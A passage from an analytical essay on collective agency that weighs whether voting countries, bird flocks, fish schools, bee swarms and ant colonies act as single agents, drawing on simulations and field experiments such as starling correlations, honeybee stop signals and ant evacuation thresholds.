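| Random dictator | 2, 4 or 9 | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result was certain to be good because the citizens' utilities add up to a utility of the same form, where A is the sum of the a's and B and D are the corresponding sums. A country under VCG is therefore exactly one agent of the assumed kind, and the small remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

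Median voting is a more informative test because the one-agent model could have failed to fit. It fits well, probably because the winning level is always close to the favourite of some citizen, whose preferences have the assumed form. An intervention may change which citizen is in the middle, but in a country with a hundred or more citizens the new one is likely to want something similar.

The random dictator does poorly because the model has to forecast pollution without being given the dictator's identity, and no single forecast can be close to 2, 4 and 9 at once. Once the dictator is drawn, the country follows that citizen's goals perfectly. If the same person ruled throughout, the country would be very easy to model as one agent. So the result counts against treating a country as an agent with stable goals when its ruler is redrawn for each vote, but not against treating dictatorships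 in general that way.

The baseline is also weak because it ignores the interventions. A better comparison would be a similar neural network that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without modelling countries as agents. Without that comparison, some or even most of the 95.0% and 88.6% might come from the network's access to data about every citizen. The agent model could also be used to predict how one country would react if another cut its pollution. Jørgensen and colleagues list this among the advantages they hope for, but the reported errors don't measure it separately.

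The simulation is presented as a proof of concept that favors simplicity over realism. The same five countries appear throughout, the citizens' preferences come from fixed ranges, and each vote concerns a single number. Real governments decide many connected questions, on which majority votes can contradict one another. Still, the results show that the voting rule can greatly affect whether one-agent models work, even when the citizens stay the same.

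### Where the two criteria disagree

The actor-critic system probably counts as a single agent under both functional closure and the behavioural criterion. The actor turns the critic's estimates into one action, much as a selector does, and the pair predictably pursues reward. A country with median voting should also pass both tests, because the vote combines its citizens' preferences into one decision that is easy to predict.

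Jørgensen and colleagues seem to disagree with Ionescu and colleagues about schools of fish. They mention a school avoiding a predator, along with an improvising jazz band, as leaderless groups that people might intuitively regard as collective agents. Ionescu and colleagues would presumably call the school open, as they do flocks and swarms, because the fish have no consolidated internal process.

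Jørgensen and colleagues use the fish school only as an illustration and don't apply their test to it. Applying it would require changing the consequences of the school's behaviour. For example, if fish bunch together when a predator approaches, an experimenter could introduce an artificial predator that hunts tight groups most successfully. If the school kept bunching after many encounters, it would resemble the thermostat, but if it learned to spread out, the one-agent model would have made a correct and fairly risky prediction.

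Even then, each fish might have learned to keep its distance for its own safety. The behavioural criterion permits agents at both levels, so this would not rule out the school's agency, but it would make that agency much less interesting. A model of self-interested fish would predict the same change and might also predict behaviour that the school model does not, such as fish competing for the safest positions. Fish schools are therefore weak evidence against functional closure until someone finds behaviour that the school's goals explain better than the goals of the fish.

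In a permanent dictatorship, the two tests disagree the other way. The country passes the behavioural test, because a model of one person predicts what it does. But the other citizens' preferences never affect the decision, so the country fails the earlier check on selectors, which varies one part's input to see whether the action ever changes. Functional closure, with that check added, seems closer to the truth here, because the agent is the dictator and the country is more like a tool.

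This distinction hardly matters to a diplomat who only wants to forecast pollution. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to change the country's policy, because persuading ordinary citizens would work under median voting but not under the dictator. An observer could also discover the difference from behaviour, but only by intervening on individual citizens, which means studying the inside of the group.

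### Does agency depend on the observer?

The behavioural criterion can seem to make agency a matter of opinion, since different observers may find different models useful. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, accept a version of this conclusion. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it senses. They argue that nobody can check any of these without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

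- **Boundary:** when a person uses a stick to feel the way, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action:** the method of Kenton and colleagues can find an agent when a researcher describes a system with one set of variables, and find none with another.
- **Goal:** a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C might have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. Excluding such goals requires a rule about which goals are meaningful.
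- **Adaptation:** a program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only changes in the program's rule count.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject this view. They object that it makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, and therefore not objective. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, because a skilled poker player can lose through bad luck, and systems that work very differently can behave alike.

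Their alternative sorts systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory but follow a fixed rule. Class III systems change their rule through their own activity. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough. The countries in the voting simulation would fail this condition, because nothing in them changes in response to their own past pollution.

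Kagan and colleagues simulated one device from each class and fed it a regularly varying signal. When they plotted output against input, the thermostat's points lay on two fixed lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past, traced the same loop on every cycle. A memristor that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that drifted. These differences are measurable and don't depend on whether anyone finds it useful to talk about goals.

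A system's class still depends on how someone describes it. The adjustable memristor belongs to Class III because its sensitivity counts as part of its rule. If an observer instead counts the sensitivity as part of its memory, the device follows one fixed rule for updating that memory and belongs to Class II. Kagan and colleagues likewise use the classical on/off thermostat as an example of Class I but a "bang-bang" thermostat, which also just switches between on and off, as an example of Class II. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about adaptation.

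But Abel and colleagues go too far when they call the choices arbitrary. A passenger's speed depends on whether someone measures it from the train or the track, but each measurement has a right answer, and for most purposes one is clearly more relevant. Similarly, once researchers have chosen the countries, the interventions and the measure of error, they can be right or wrong about whether a one-agent model predicts well. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible way to choose a frame, and leave open which principles are defensible.

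Functional closure has the same problem, even though it concerns a group's internal processes. In the layered agents that Ionescu and colleagues design, the program specifies which components belong to which layer, so observers have little to disagree about. A starling flock has no such specification, so an observer has to decide whether the constant adjustments between birds are an internal process of the flock or merely contact between separate birds. Whether the flock counts as open depends on that decision.

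## Flocks: simulations and field measurements

The standard computer models of flocking seem to support the claim that nothing in a flock combines the birds' tendencies into one output, because they produce convincing flocks from rules that don't refer to the flock as a whole.

### Two models of flocking

In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated flocking birds, which he called "boids", using three rules. As Sar and Ghosh (2023) explain in *Flocking and swarming in a multi-agent dynamical system*, each boid avoids collisions with nearby boids (separation), matches their speed and direction (alignment), and moves towards their average position (cohesion). The rules don't specify the flock's shape or route, and no boid stores them.

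In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues simulated flocking with a single rule in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*. Every particle moves at the same constant speed. At each step it takes the average direction of the particles within a fixed radius, including itself, plus a random error. Suppose a particle heading east has one neighbour heading east and another heading north. The three directions add up to two steps east and one step north, so the particle turns to about 27° north of east, before the random error is added.

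When the particles are densely packed and the errors are small, they all end up moving the same way. The rule doesn't favour any direction, so another run would produce a different one. To measure the order in a group, Vicsek and colleagues add up the velocities and divide the length of the result by the number of particles times their speed. This gives a value close to 0 if the directions are random and 1 if they all match. For the three particles in the example, it is about 0.75. Order appears once the errors fall below a critical size. Vicsek and colleagues thought that it appeared gradually, but *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) notes that later work found a sudden jump. The researchers calculate this measure of order from outside the flock. No particle uses it, so calculating it differently would not affect the flock.

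These models show that a flock can form without any part of it representing the flock. That doesn't prove that flocks are open, because a Hopfield network can recall a letter that no single neuron stores.

More sophisticated members don't have to change this. In *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs*, Giardini, Hardy and daCunha (2026) gave each simulated animal a small neural network and evolved the networks under 3,024 combinations of conditions. An animal's score depended only on how close it stayed to its nearest neighbours. In more orderly groups, the networks' hidden neurons had more complex activity patterns, while steering became a simpler function of what the animals sensed. All of this processing took place inside individual animals, each sensing at most eight neighbours. Group patterns were most varied when each animal sensed six, close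 to the number starlings seem to follow.

### Starlings over Rome

For *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues photographed starlings near Rome's main railway station and reconstructed the birds' positions in three dimensions in ten flocking events, with up to 2,600 birds. They inferred how far a bird's interactions with its neighbours extend from the birds' spacing, because the rule each bird follows can't be observed directly. A starling's nearest neighbour is rarely straight ahead or straight behind. This pattern fades for more distant neighbours and disappears after about the sixth or seventh.

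The limit on which neighbours influence a bird could have been a fixed distance or a fixed number of birds, and the flocks differed enough in density to show which. The average gap between nearest neighbours ranged from 0.68 to 1.51 metres, so the same radius contained ten birds in the densest flock and one in the sparsest. The number of influential neighbours stayed about the same across flocks, while the distance to them was greater in sparser flocks.

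Ballerini and colleagues adapted Vicsek's model to compare how two rules for following neighbours affect a flock attacked by a simulated predator. The flock most often broke into five pieces when each bird followed all the others within a fixed distance, but most often stayed whole when each followed a fixed number of neighbours. A local rule can therefore keep a group together under attack without any decision by the group.

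A bird's influence may travel much further than its seven nearest neighbours if each bird passes it on to the next. Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009), in *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, looked for this in 24 flocking events with 122 to 4,268 birds each. The flocks were very orderly, averaging 0.96 on Vicsek's scale. That order alone would make any two birds' velocities similar, so the researchers subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's and compared what remained.

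Birds close together tended to deviate from the average in the same way, and birds far apart in opposite ways. The correlation reached zero at a distance of about 0.35 times the flock's length, or 3.5 metres in a flock 10 metres long and 28 metres in one of 80 metres. For speed alone, the figure was 0.36.

The correlation has to cross zero somewhere, because deviations from an average add up to zero. But that doesn't require the crossing point to move outwards as flocks get bigger. When Cavagna and colleagues replaced the real deviations with artificial ones whose correlation died out over a short range, the crossing point stayed near that range.

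They conclude that a change in one bird's behaviour affects all the others, so the flock can respond as one. They also argue that a leader would make it respond worse. If every bird copied one leader, the flock would be orderly, but a bird that spotted a falcon would affect the rest only if the leader noticed the falcon too. This is a problem for the view that acting as one requires a bird in charge, but less of a problem for functional closure, because a selector receives proposals from all the parts and a leader need not receive any.

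The correlations are calculated from the birds' movements at single moments, so they don't show which bird influenced which. *Colloquium* (2017), a review of the physics of living systems, suggests that long-range correlations in direction might occur in any group that has settled on a common direction when all directions were equally available. Magnets behave similarly. Correlations in speed need another explanation, and the review suggests that flocks might be at a critical point, a balance between order and disorder at which a system responds most strongly to disturbance. *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control in natural flocks of birds* (2021) confirms the long-range correlations in speed but finds that starling flocks are too orderly for the usual kind of critical point. It proposes instead that each bird controls its speed only weakly near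 its normal value, and neither this proposal nor the review's attributes a goal to the flock.

### A simulated flock with a boundary

In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) argue that a flock can be a joint agent. They simulated 100 birds, one in each cell of a ten-by-ten grid. Each bird has one of four headings and observes the headings of its eight neighbours. The simulation uses active inference, a theory that agents perceive and act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. Each bird infers its own heading from its neighbours' headings and prefers to see those headings stay the same. They built Reynolds's rules into the birds' expectations, weighting alignment at 4, avoiding collisions at 2 and staying with the group at 1. The birds start with random headings and gradually align.

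Maisto and colleagues then draw a Markov blanket around the aligned birds. A simple example of a blanket is an office that deals with the public only through a receptionist. Once someone knows everything the receptionist has heard and said, learning more about the customers won't help them predict what the back office does. In symbols,

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

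Blanket states that carry influence inwards are "sensory", like what the receptionist hears, and those that carry it outwards are "active", like what the receptionist says.

Maisto and colleagues don't test this equation on their birds. They count how often each pair of birds had the same heading over a period, then use the Fiedler vector, a standard method for splitting networks, to place the birds along a line according to those counts. Birds towards one end count as inside the flock, those towards the other end as outside, and those nearest the middle, typically 10–20% of all the birds, as the blanket. A blanket bird is active if it has stronger links to the inside, and sensory if it has stronger links to the outside.

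This is a reasonable way to find birds that flew alike, but it would label some birds as a blanket in almost any data. Birds can also share a heading without influencing each other. If two birds at opposite corners of the grid picked headings at random, they would match at least once in six steps with probability 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%.

Real blankets are easy to find in such a grid, but they don't distinguish the flock from any other patch of birds. As long as the birds stay in their cells and respond only to their neighbours, all influence between a patch and the rest passes through the birds around it. Someone who knew the full history of a surrounding ring two birds thick would learn nothing more about the patch from the birds beyond the ring. (A ring one bird thick isn't enough, because each bird in it may respond to both sides at once, so knowing its behaviour can make each side informative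 about the other.) Every patch has such a blanket, including one whose birds all head in different directions.

The observer needs the ring's history because the inside and the outside both carry traces of what the ring did earlier. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) uses two standard models to make the related point that a system's long-run statistics may not contain a Markov blanket even when its inside and outside have no direct connection.

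### From a blanket to an agent

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) object more generally to how researchers use blankets. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which help a researcher make inferences within a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real boundaries of things. The terms are named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) agree that it is dangerous to conclude from a blanket in a model that the thing itself has such a boundary.

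*The empire strikes back* (2021) responds to an early version of the criticism by arguing that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical idea, applied to static inference in one case and to changing systems in the other. It adds that researchers can treat blankets purely as tools. This defends the mathematics but weakens the argument about flocks. If a blanket is only a tool, drawing one around a flock shows only that someone can model the flock as an agent. The model is then worth using only if it predicts something, as under Dennett's test.

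Markov blankets may also be too common to identify agents. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket, and raised candle flames as a problem because their boundaries keep changing. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers that nearly all systems with enough dimensions have weakened blankets, which allow some leakage. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses blankets to define types of object in general. If these replies are right, flocks and flames both have blankets.

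### The predator and the scattering birds

Maisto and colleagues also test how their flock reacts to danger. A predator appears at a random place at step 5, when the birds are still disorganised, and at another random place at step 35, when a large flock has formed. Each time it vanishes after one step. Birds that sense it become stressed and flee in random directions, and the stress spreads to their neighbours. A bird stays stressed for about two steps and then ignores further danger for ten.

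The researchers ran 500 simulations and excluded 32 in which the first alarm hadn't died down before the late attack. Alignment fell sooner after the late attack than after the early one, although stress spread in the same way both times. The researchers suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a large flock. A simpler explanation is that a more aligned group has more alignment to lose. If all the birds share a heading and a fifth of them switch to random headings, the share of matching pairs falls from 100% to about 73%. If the headings are already random, the share stays at about 25% however many birds switch.

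The simulated birds also lose coordination when they respond, whereas real starlings dodge a falcon and regroup. Cavagna and colleagues argue that a wave of panic can cross a flock without producing a collective response, because it gives the birds no information about which way to turn or how to stay together.

The most original part of the study concerns synergy, the information that birds carry jointly but not singly. Maisto and colleagues divided the grid into four quadrants and ran 1,000 simulations. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs of birds, they calculated how much the two headings revealed about the predator's quadrant, separately and together. Their definition of synergy simplifies to

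S = I(both headings; quadrant) − I(more informative heading; quadrant).

They compared the results with 500 sets of shuffled predator positions to see what chance alone would produce. In the table, distance is the number of steps between two birds on the grid, counting a diagonal step as one.

| Pairs of birds | Early attack | Late attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs | Not significant | Significant |
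| Distance 1 | Significant | Significant |
| Distance 3 | Not significant | Significant |
| Distance 5 | Not significant | Significant |
| Distance 7 | Not significant | Not significant |

Under this formula, simple pooling can look like synergy. If one heading revealed whether the predator was in the north or the south, and the other revealed whether it was in the east or the west, each would give 1 bit and together they would give 2 bits. S would then be 1 bit, even though each bird's information was useful by itself. But pooling requires single headings to be informative, and on average they revealed no more than chance would, so the synergy looks genuine.

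The information that two birds' headings jointly carry about the predator probably has an ordinary source, though. The flock's direction varies from run to run, so one bird's heading gives little information about the predator. Neighbouring birds usually match, however, except where the predator struck. Comparing two headings shows whether the birds match, much as in exclusive-or, and a mismatch is a clue that the attack was nearby. This would explain why the effect is stronger after the late attack, since birds in a disorganised group mismatch anyway. Trampled grass carries information about where someone walked in much the same way, without the field having any knowledge of it.

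The calculation also includes single birds' headings but leaves out their stress, which is the best information they have. At the moment of attack, only birds near the predator are stressed. A bird in the middle of a quadrant is next to the predator in nearly one run in ten, and its stress then shows which quadrant the predator is in. Averaged over all runs, its stress provides roughly 0.2 bits.

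Measuring pairs of birds can't show that the flock uses the information those pairs carry. Only the researchers compare the headings of two birds five cells apart, and they need 1,000 runs in which they already know where the predator was. For the information to belong to the flock in the sense that functional closure requires, something in the flock would have to act on it, for example by turning all the birds away from the dangerous quadrant.

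Maisto and colleagues call the flock's knowledge implicit, and suggest that the flock *is* a model of its situation rather than *having* one. This fairly describes their simulation, but it gives little reason to attribute interiority to the flock. Interiority requires access to internal states, and a system can be a model of something without such access.

### Emergence in boids and fish

A different approach asks whether the flock's movement predicts its own future better than its members do. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, take a group-level feature V, such as the flock's centre of mass, and calculate

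Ψ = I(V now; V later) − the sum, over all members, of I(member now; V later).

If Ψ (psi) is positive, V is said to have causal emergence, although "causal" here refers to predictive power and not causation in the usual sense. In a simulation of ten boids, Ψ was positive when the boids avoided one another moderately. With no avoidance, the boids circled a slow-moving centre and Ψ was negative.

A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum can count the same information many times. If three boids each reveal the same 1 bit about the future centre of mass, and the present centre of mass reveals that bit too, Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back the extra copies of information that all the members share. The example has two extra copies, so the score rises to 0. Sas, Rosas and colleagues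 repeated the simulation and also studied six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, in a shallow tank.

| Group | Original Ψ | Corrected Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Boids, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boids, strong avoidance | 0.34 | About the same |
| Ayu schools | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction changes the conclusion about both the circling boids and the real fish. But boids with strong avoidance also score above zero, even though they no longer fly together. Rosas and colleagues also found a positive Ψ for moving patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A positive score is therefore poor evidence of agency. Both studies describe a model in which boids fly towards the centre of the flock. If that means the whole flock and not just the nearby boids, every boid already responds to the centre of mass, so the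 centre's predictive power is less surprising.

A positive Ψ is also easier to achieve than informational closure, because Ψ compares the centre of mass with the members taken one at a time. A forecast based on the centre of mass could be better than ten separate forecasts, each based on one fish, and still be worse than a single forecast based on all ten. Neither study makes the second comparison.

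Sas and colleagues also looked for downward causation, in which the group-level feature predicts a single member's future behavior better than the members' separate states do. This is closer to functional closure, because a selector's output is supposed to direct the parts. The corrected score for the fish was −1.10, which they take to suggest that the schools have no downward causation, but only a positive score on this measure is conclusive.

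### Cutting a school in two

Integrated information, written Φ (phi), comes from a theory of consciousness, but it can also measure how far a system's causal organisation depends on all its parts being connected. To calculate it, a researcher divides a model of the system in two, blocks the influence of one part on the other, and measures how much the causal organisation changes. Φ is the change produced by the least damaging cut, so it is 0 if some cut makes no difference.

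*Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory* (Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2020) calculated Φ for schools of two to five ayu, using 13 recordings of 10 to 15 minutes. The pattern of Φ values changed abruptly between three fish and four. Two measures of shared and transferred information that are used more often than Φ showed no such break, and neither did a boids model. The researchers connect the break with leadership, because in larger schools the cut that lost the least information tended to separate one fish from the rest.

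The result for boids suggests that real fish have some organisation that Reynolds's rules leave out, so a school isn't necessarily open just because a simulated flock is.

The result also depends on many choices the researchers made. Unlike a neuron, which either fires or doesn't, a fish has no obvious "on" state, so they had to define one. They counted a fish as on if it was turning fast enough and another fish was close enough and in its field of view. Closeness is mutual, so when distance is the only condition that matters, two fish in a pair always switch on together by definition. The researchers also assumed that every fish could influence every other.

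In a follow-up, *Four-Types of IIT-Induced Group Integrity of Plecoglossus altivelis* (2020), Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues interpret Φ as "group integrity". They varied the time step from about 0.04 seconds to 1 second and found that differences in how the fish interacted seemed to fade at longer steps. They also associate leadership with low Φ, because influence then runs mostly one way. This fits the point about starlings that a leader doesn't make a group more unified. With so few recordings, though, the break between three fish and four is a better reason to run more experiments than to conclude that four fish make one agent.

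### What kind of closure a flock has

A flock has a statistical boundary, but so does any patch of birds in a grid like the one Maisto and colleagues used. A flock's members do little to maintain one another. Its centre of mass may predict its own movement fairly well, but the studies of boids and ayu don't show whether knowing everything about the members would improve the prediction. The flock's informational closure is therefore unproven.

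In Vicsek's model, the common direction depends on the directions of many particles, and changing one particle's direction can change the result. The model therefore passes the earlier check on selectors, and the starling correlations suggest that real flocks may pass it too. So the claim that nothing combines the birds' tendencies is too strong. If selection doesn't need a separate component, a flock has a simple form of it.

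But that selection has no evident purpose. The particles in Vicsek's model settle on an arbitrary direction, and no direction is better than another. A flock would look much more like an agent if it combined clues from different birds to choose a safer direction. The Rome studies recorded how starlings flew over their roost but didn't test this. The simulated birds that met a predator only scattered. An experimenter could show birds on opposite sides of a flock different signals, which locate a threat only when combined, and see which way the flock turns.

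## Insect colonies and robot swarms: experiments

Social insects are good animals for testing whether a group without a leader can make decisions that serve the group. A honeybee swarm looking for a home can choose a good or bad one, and an experimenter who builds the candidate homes knows whether it chose well. When a flock chooses a direction, by contrast, one direction may be no better than another.

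People use the word "swarm" for very different groups, so it is little help in deciding whether a group counts as a single agent. A band of young locusts eats as it marches and is not known to compare destinations, whereas a honeybee swarm compares nest sites, commits to one and flies there. Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, defines a swarm as a flat group whose members are essentially anonymous and replaceable and can interact with only a few others. Locusts fit this definition well, but honeybees fit it less well because several hundred of the oldest bees do the scouting while thousands of others wait.

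### Rival camps in a honeybee swarm

Perhaps a dozen scouts find suitable cavities, and their dances recruit others. According to *The neglected bee trees*, every scout eventually stops dancing, however good her site is. Support for a site therefore lasts only if new scouts keep joining, and support for poor sites fades.

Scouts also use signals to stop one another's dances. For *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Seeley, Visscher and colleagues filmed scouts lunging at dancers, butting them and vibrating for about a fifth of a second. One signal rarely ends a dance, but the effect is cumulative, and dancers stopped on average 36 seconds after the first signal.

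To find out who was stopping whom, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest cavities. They offered each swarm two identical boxes and painted the scouts at one box pink and those at the other yellow. They offered two more swarms only one box.

| | While choosing | After choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signals from the rival camp (two boxes) | 213 | 185 |
| Stop signals from the dancer's own camp (two boxes) | 24 | 210 |
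| Dancers who received any, two boxes | 66% | 77% |
| Dancers who received any, one box | 26% | 86% |

While the scouts were choosing, about 90% of the signals came from the other camp. Afterwards, the signals came from both camps, roughly in proportion to the number of marked scouts in each. Seeley and colleagues think the later signals shut down recruitment, so that all the scouts are back on the cluster when it leaves.

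The contrast is large, but it comes from four swarms, and the researchers didn't block the signals to see what a swarm does without them. Their evidence that the signals end dances is that, even in long dances, the signals were concentrated in the last few circuits. If long dances merely attracted more signals, the signals should have become common midway through.

### Breaking a tie

A swarm with two equally good nest sites to choose from could get stuck and never take off, or it could take off and split. Seeley and colleagues compared three mathematical models of how a swarm chooses between such sites. In the first, scouts directly persuade scouts from the other site to switch, and in the second, they give stop signals to any dancer they meet. Both models end in a stable tie. In the third, which matches what the bees did, scouts aim their stop signals at dancers for the other site, and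 this breaks the tie if the signals are frequent enough.

A simplified version shows why. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts committed to two equal sites, and *u* the share committed to neither. Uncommitted scouts find each site unaided at rate *g* and follow dancers at rate *r*. Committed scouts give up at rate *k*, and stop signals between the camps work at rate *s*:

change in a = gu + rau − ka − sab

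change in b = gu + rbu − kb − sab

Both camps lose the same number of scouts to stop signals, but that is a larger share of the smaller camp. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that any gap between the camps changes at the rate (ru − k)(a − b), so it widens if ru is greater than k. When the camps are stuck at an equal size x, ru is greater than k only if sx² > gu. The tie therefore breaks if stop signals silence the scouts in each camp faster than new scouts discover that camp's site on their own.

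When signals are frequent and the sites are equally good, the full model settles on one at random. If one site is better by a large enough margin, the model settles on that site.

This closely resembles a standard model of decisions in the brain, in which groups of neurons accumulate evidence for different options, inhibit one another and compete to reach a threshold. Marshall and colleagues had already shown in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (2009) that insect colonies might use such a competition to decide as fast as possible for a given error rate. The first of the three models, the one with direct switching, comes from that work, and it can get stuck when the options are equal even though it can be optimal in theory.

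The comparison between colonies and brains is imperfect because some neural models assume that evidence about every option arrives at an equal, steady rate, whereas a colony has to send scouts to collect it. UKRI's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insects*, a funder's description of related research, makes this point but adds that brains also have to look for information, for example when an animal moves its eyes.

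In these models, neither the brain nor the colony has a separate part that collects all the evidence and chooses an option. This similarity matters for functional closure because, if competition between groups of neurons can count as selection, competition between groups of scouts probably can too.

### From a choice to an action

After a competition produces one winner, the whole group still has to act on the result. In a bee swarm, scouts prompt this by making a sound called piping, and the waiting bees respond by warming their flight muscles to about 35°C.

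In *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) asked how scouts know when to start. They might wait until all the dancers agree, or until enough scouts have gathered at one site. The deciding event would happen on the cluster in the first case and at the future nest in the second.

Seeley and Visscher put swarms of about 7,500 bees on a nearly treeless island in Maine, with two nest boxes 250 metres away in different directions. Each box had a glass wall backing onto a dark hut, where an observer counted the scouts inside every five minutes. A camera and microphones recorded the dancing and piping on the cluster.

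Piping began when 10 to 15 or more scouts were at one of the boxes. Agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping. In one swarm, piping started three times in one afternoon, each time with at least 15 scouts at the same box, and on two of those occasions the dancers were almost evenly split between the boxes. The piping stopped twice when storm clouds arrived, though many scouts were still at the box and the dancing for it was strong.

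The evidence for a quorum is weaker than the evidence against unanimity. Seeley and Visscher measured the number of scouts that coincided with the start of piping, but they didn't add or remove scouts to see whether this changed when piping began. They suggest that a quorum balances speed and accuracy, because the swarm doesn't have to wait for the last dissenter.

After the piping, scouts set off the flight by running through the cluster buzzing their wings, then streak through the airborne swarm towards the new home, according to *Initiation of Absconding-Swarm Emigration in the Social Wasp Polybia occidentalis*. *Moving without a purpose* reports that swarms couldn't guide themselves before the buzzing phase even when the dancers largely agreed on a direction, so agreement alone isn't enough for the swarm to act on.

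Unlike the flocks in the Rome studies, a bee swarm combines the contributions of many scouts into one choice of destination, which then directs thousands of bees that never inspected a site. This is a consolidated internal process by any reasonable reading of the functional closure proposal, so Ionescu and colleagues are wrong to call swarms open if they mean swarms of this kind. The consolidation can fail, though. Seeley and Visscher cite an earlier study in which 2 of 19 swarms took off while two groups of scouts were still dancing for different sites.

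### Ant colonies that avoid their members' mistakes

A colony's choice might just be the choice of a few well-informed insects. Experiments on *Temnothorax*, small ants that often move to new nests, compare colonies with single ants on the same task.

One task tests whether a decoy, an option nobody should want, changes the choice between two others. For example, a shopper torn between a cheap phone and a good one may choose the good one after seeing a third phone that costs as much but is worse. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave ants two nests and sometimes added an unattractive third. Single ants changed their preference between the first two depending on the decoy, but whole colonies didn't. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that 26 colonies split about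 equally between the two nests, and still did when the decoy resembled one of them but had an even brighter interior.

*Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* found that a single worker can make the colony's whole decision if she has timely access to all the options, but that such workers are more prone than colonies to certain systematic errors. This counts against the idea that a few informed ants decide for everyone, because colonies should then make those errors as often as the workers do.

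Colonies may resist decoys simply because most ants never see all the options. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* argues that each ant need only accept or reject the nest in front of her. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* explains how these separate decisions can produce a comparison between nests if ants have different standards. Suppose nest A has quality 4 and nest B has quality 6. Of 100 ants, 30 accept anything above 3, another 20 accept anything above 5, and the other 50 insist on at least 7. Nest A gets 30 acceptances and nest B gets 50. The difference comes from the 20 ants who accept B but not A, and none of them has to compare the two nests. A decoy wouldn't change any ant's standard, so it wouldn't change the result.

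On this account, the colony makes the comparison. But it also means that consistency alone is modest evidence of a unified agent, because a simple tally of independent answers is consistent too. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* cautions that single ants can still compare nests, and that the experiments test a worker in an unnatural situation, because she rarely decides anything in isolation from her colony.

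Other results are harder to explain as a tally of independent votes. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, varied how much two nests differed in quality. Colonies picked the better nest more often than single ants when the difference was small, and less often when it was large. If the ants voted independently, colonies would be expected to do better in both cases. In the researchers' model, the pattern results from ants recruiting other ants. This feedback magnifies a slight advantage, but it can also lock a colony into a poor nest that happened to get an early lead.

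Colonies also differ from single ants in how long they take to decide. In *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*, single ants, like people, took longer to choose between similar nests than between less similar ones, while colonies chose faster when the nests were similar. Choosing quickly makes sense in that case because little is at stake when the nests are nearly the same.

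### A temperature threshold that no ant has

Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, looked for a colony-level property in a simpler setting. They used clonal raider ants, which have no queen and reproduce by cloning, so they could match the ants for age and genes. Each colony settled on a plaster floor at 26°C. Every two hours, the researchers warmed the whole floor evenly for 15 minutes and recorded whether the ants evacuated. Because the heat was even, no ant's position gave her better information than the others had.

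The ants left or stayed as a group. At 33°C, where evacuation was uncertain, the average correlation between two ants' decisions was 0.42. Colonies of 36 had an even chance of evacuating at about 34°C. In tests of colonies of 10 to 200 ants, larger colonies tolerated higher temperatures.

Two familiar accounts of group sensing predict otherwise. If a colony pooled its members' temperature estimates, a larger colony would be more accurate but leave at the same temperature. If any one ant could raise the alarm, a larger colony would leave sooner, because it would be more likely to contain a sensitive ant.

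The recordings suggest that the ants respond in two stages. In the first few minutes, each ant seems to respond to the heat independently, and at intermediate temperatures about half of them become active. Over the next 5 to 10 minutes, the colony shifts towards having almost all its ants active or almost all at rest, so some ants end up acting against their first response.

In Gal and Kronauer's model, excited ants encourage the others to leave and calm ants hold them back. Excitement spreads by touch, and an ant in a crowded nest can touch only so many others, so this effect doesn't grow with the colony. The calming effect might come from an airborne chemical, whose concentration does grow. If P is the strength of the excitement, R the strength of the calming and N the number of ants, the colony evacuates once the share of excited ants passes

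NR / (P + NR).

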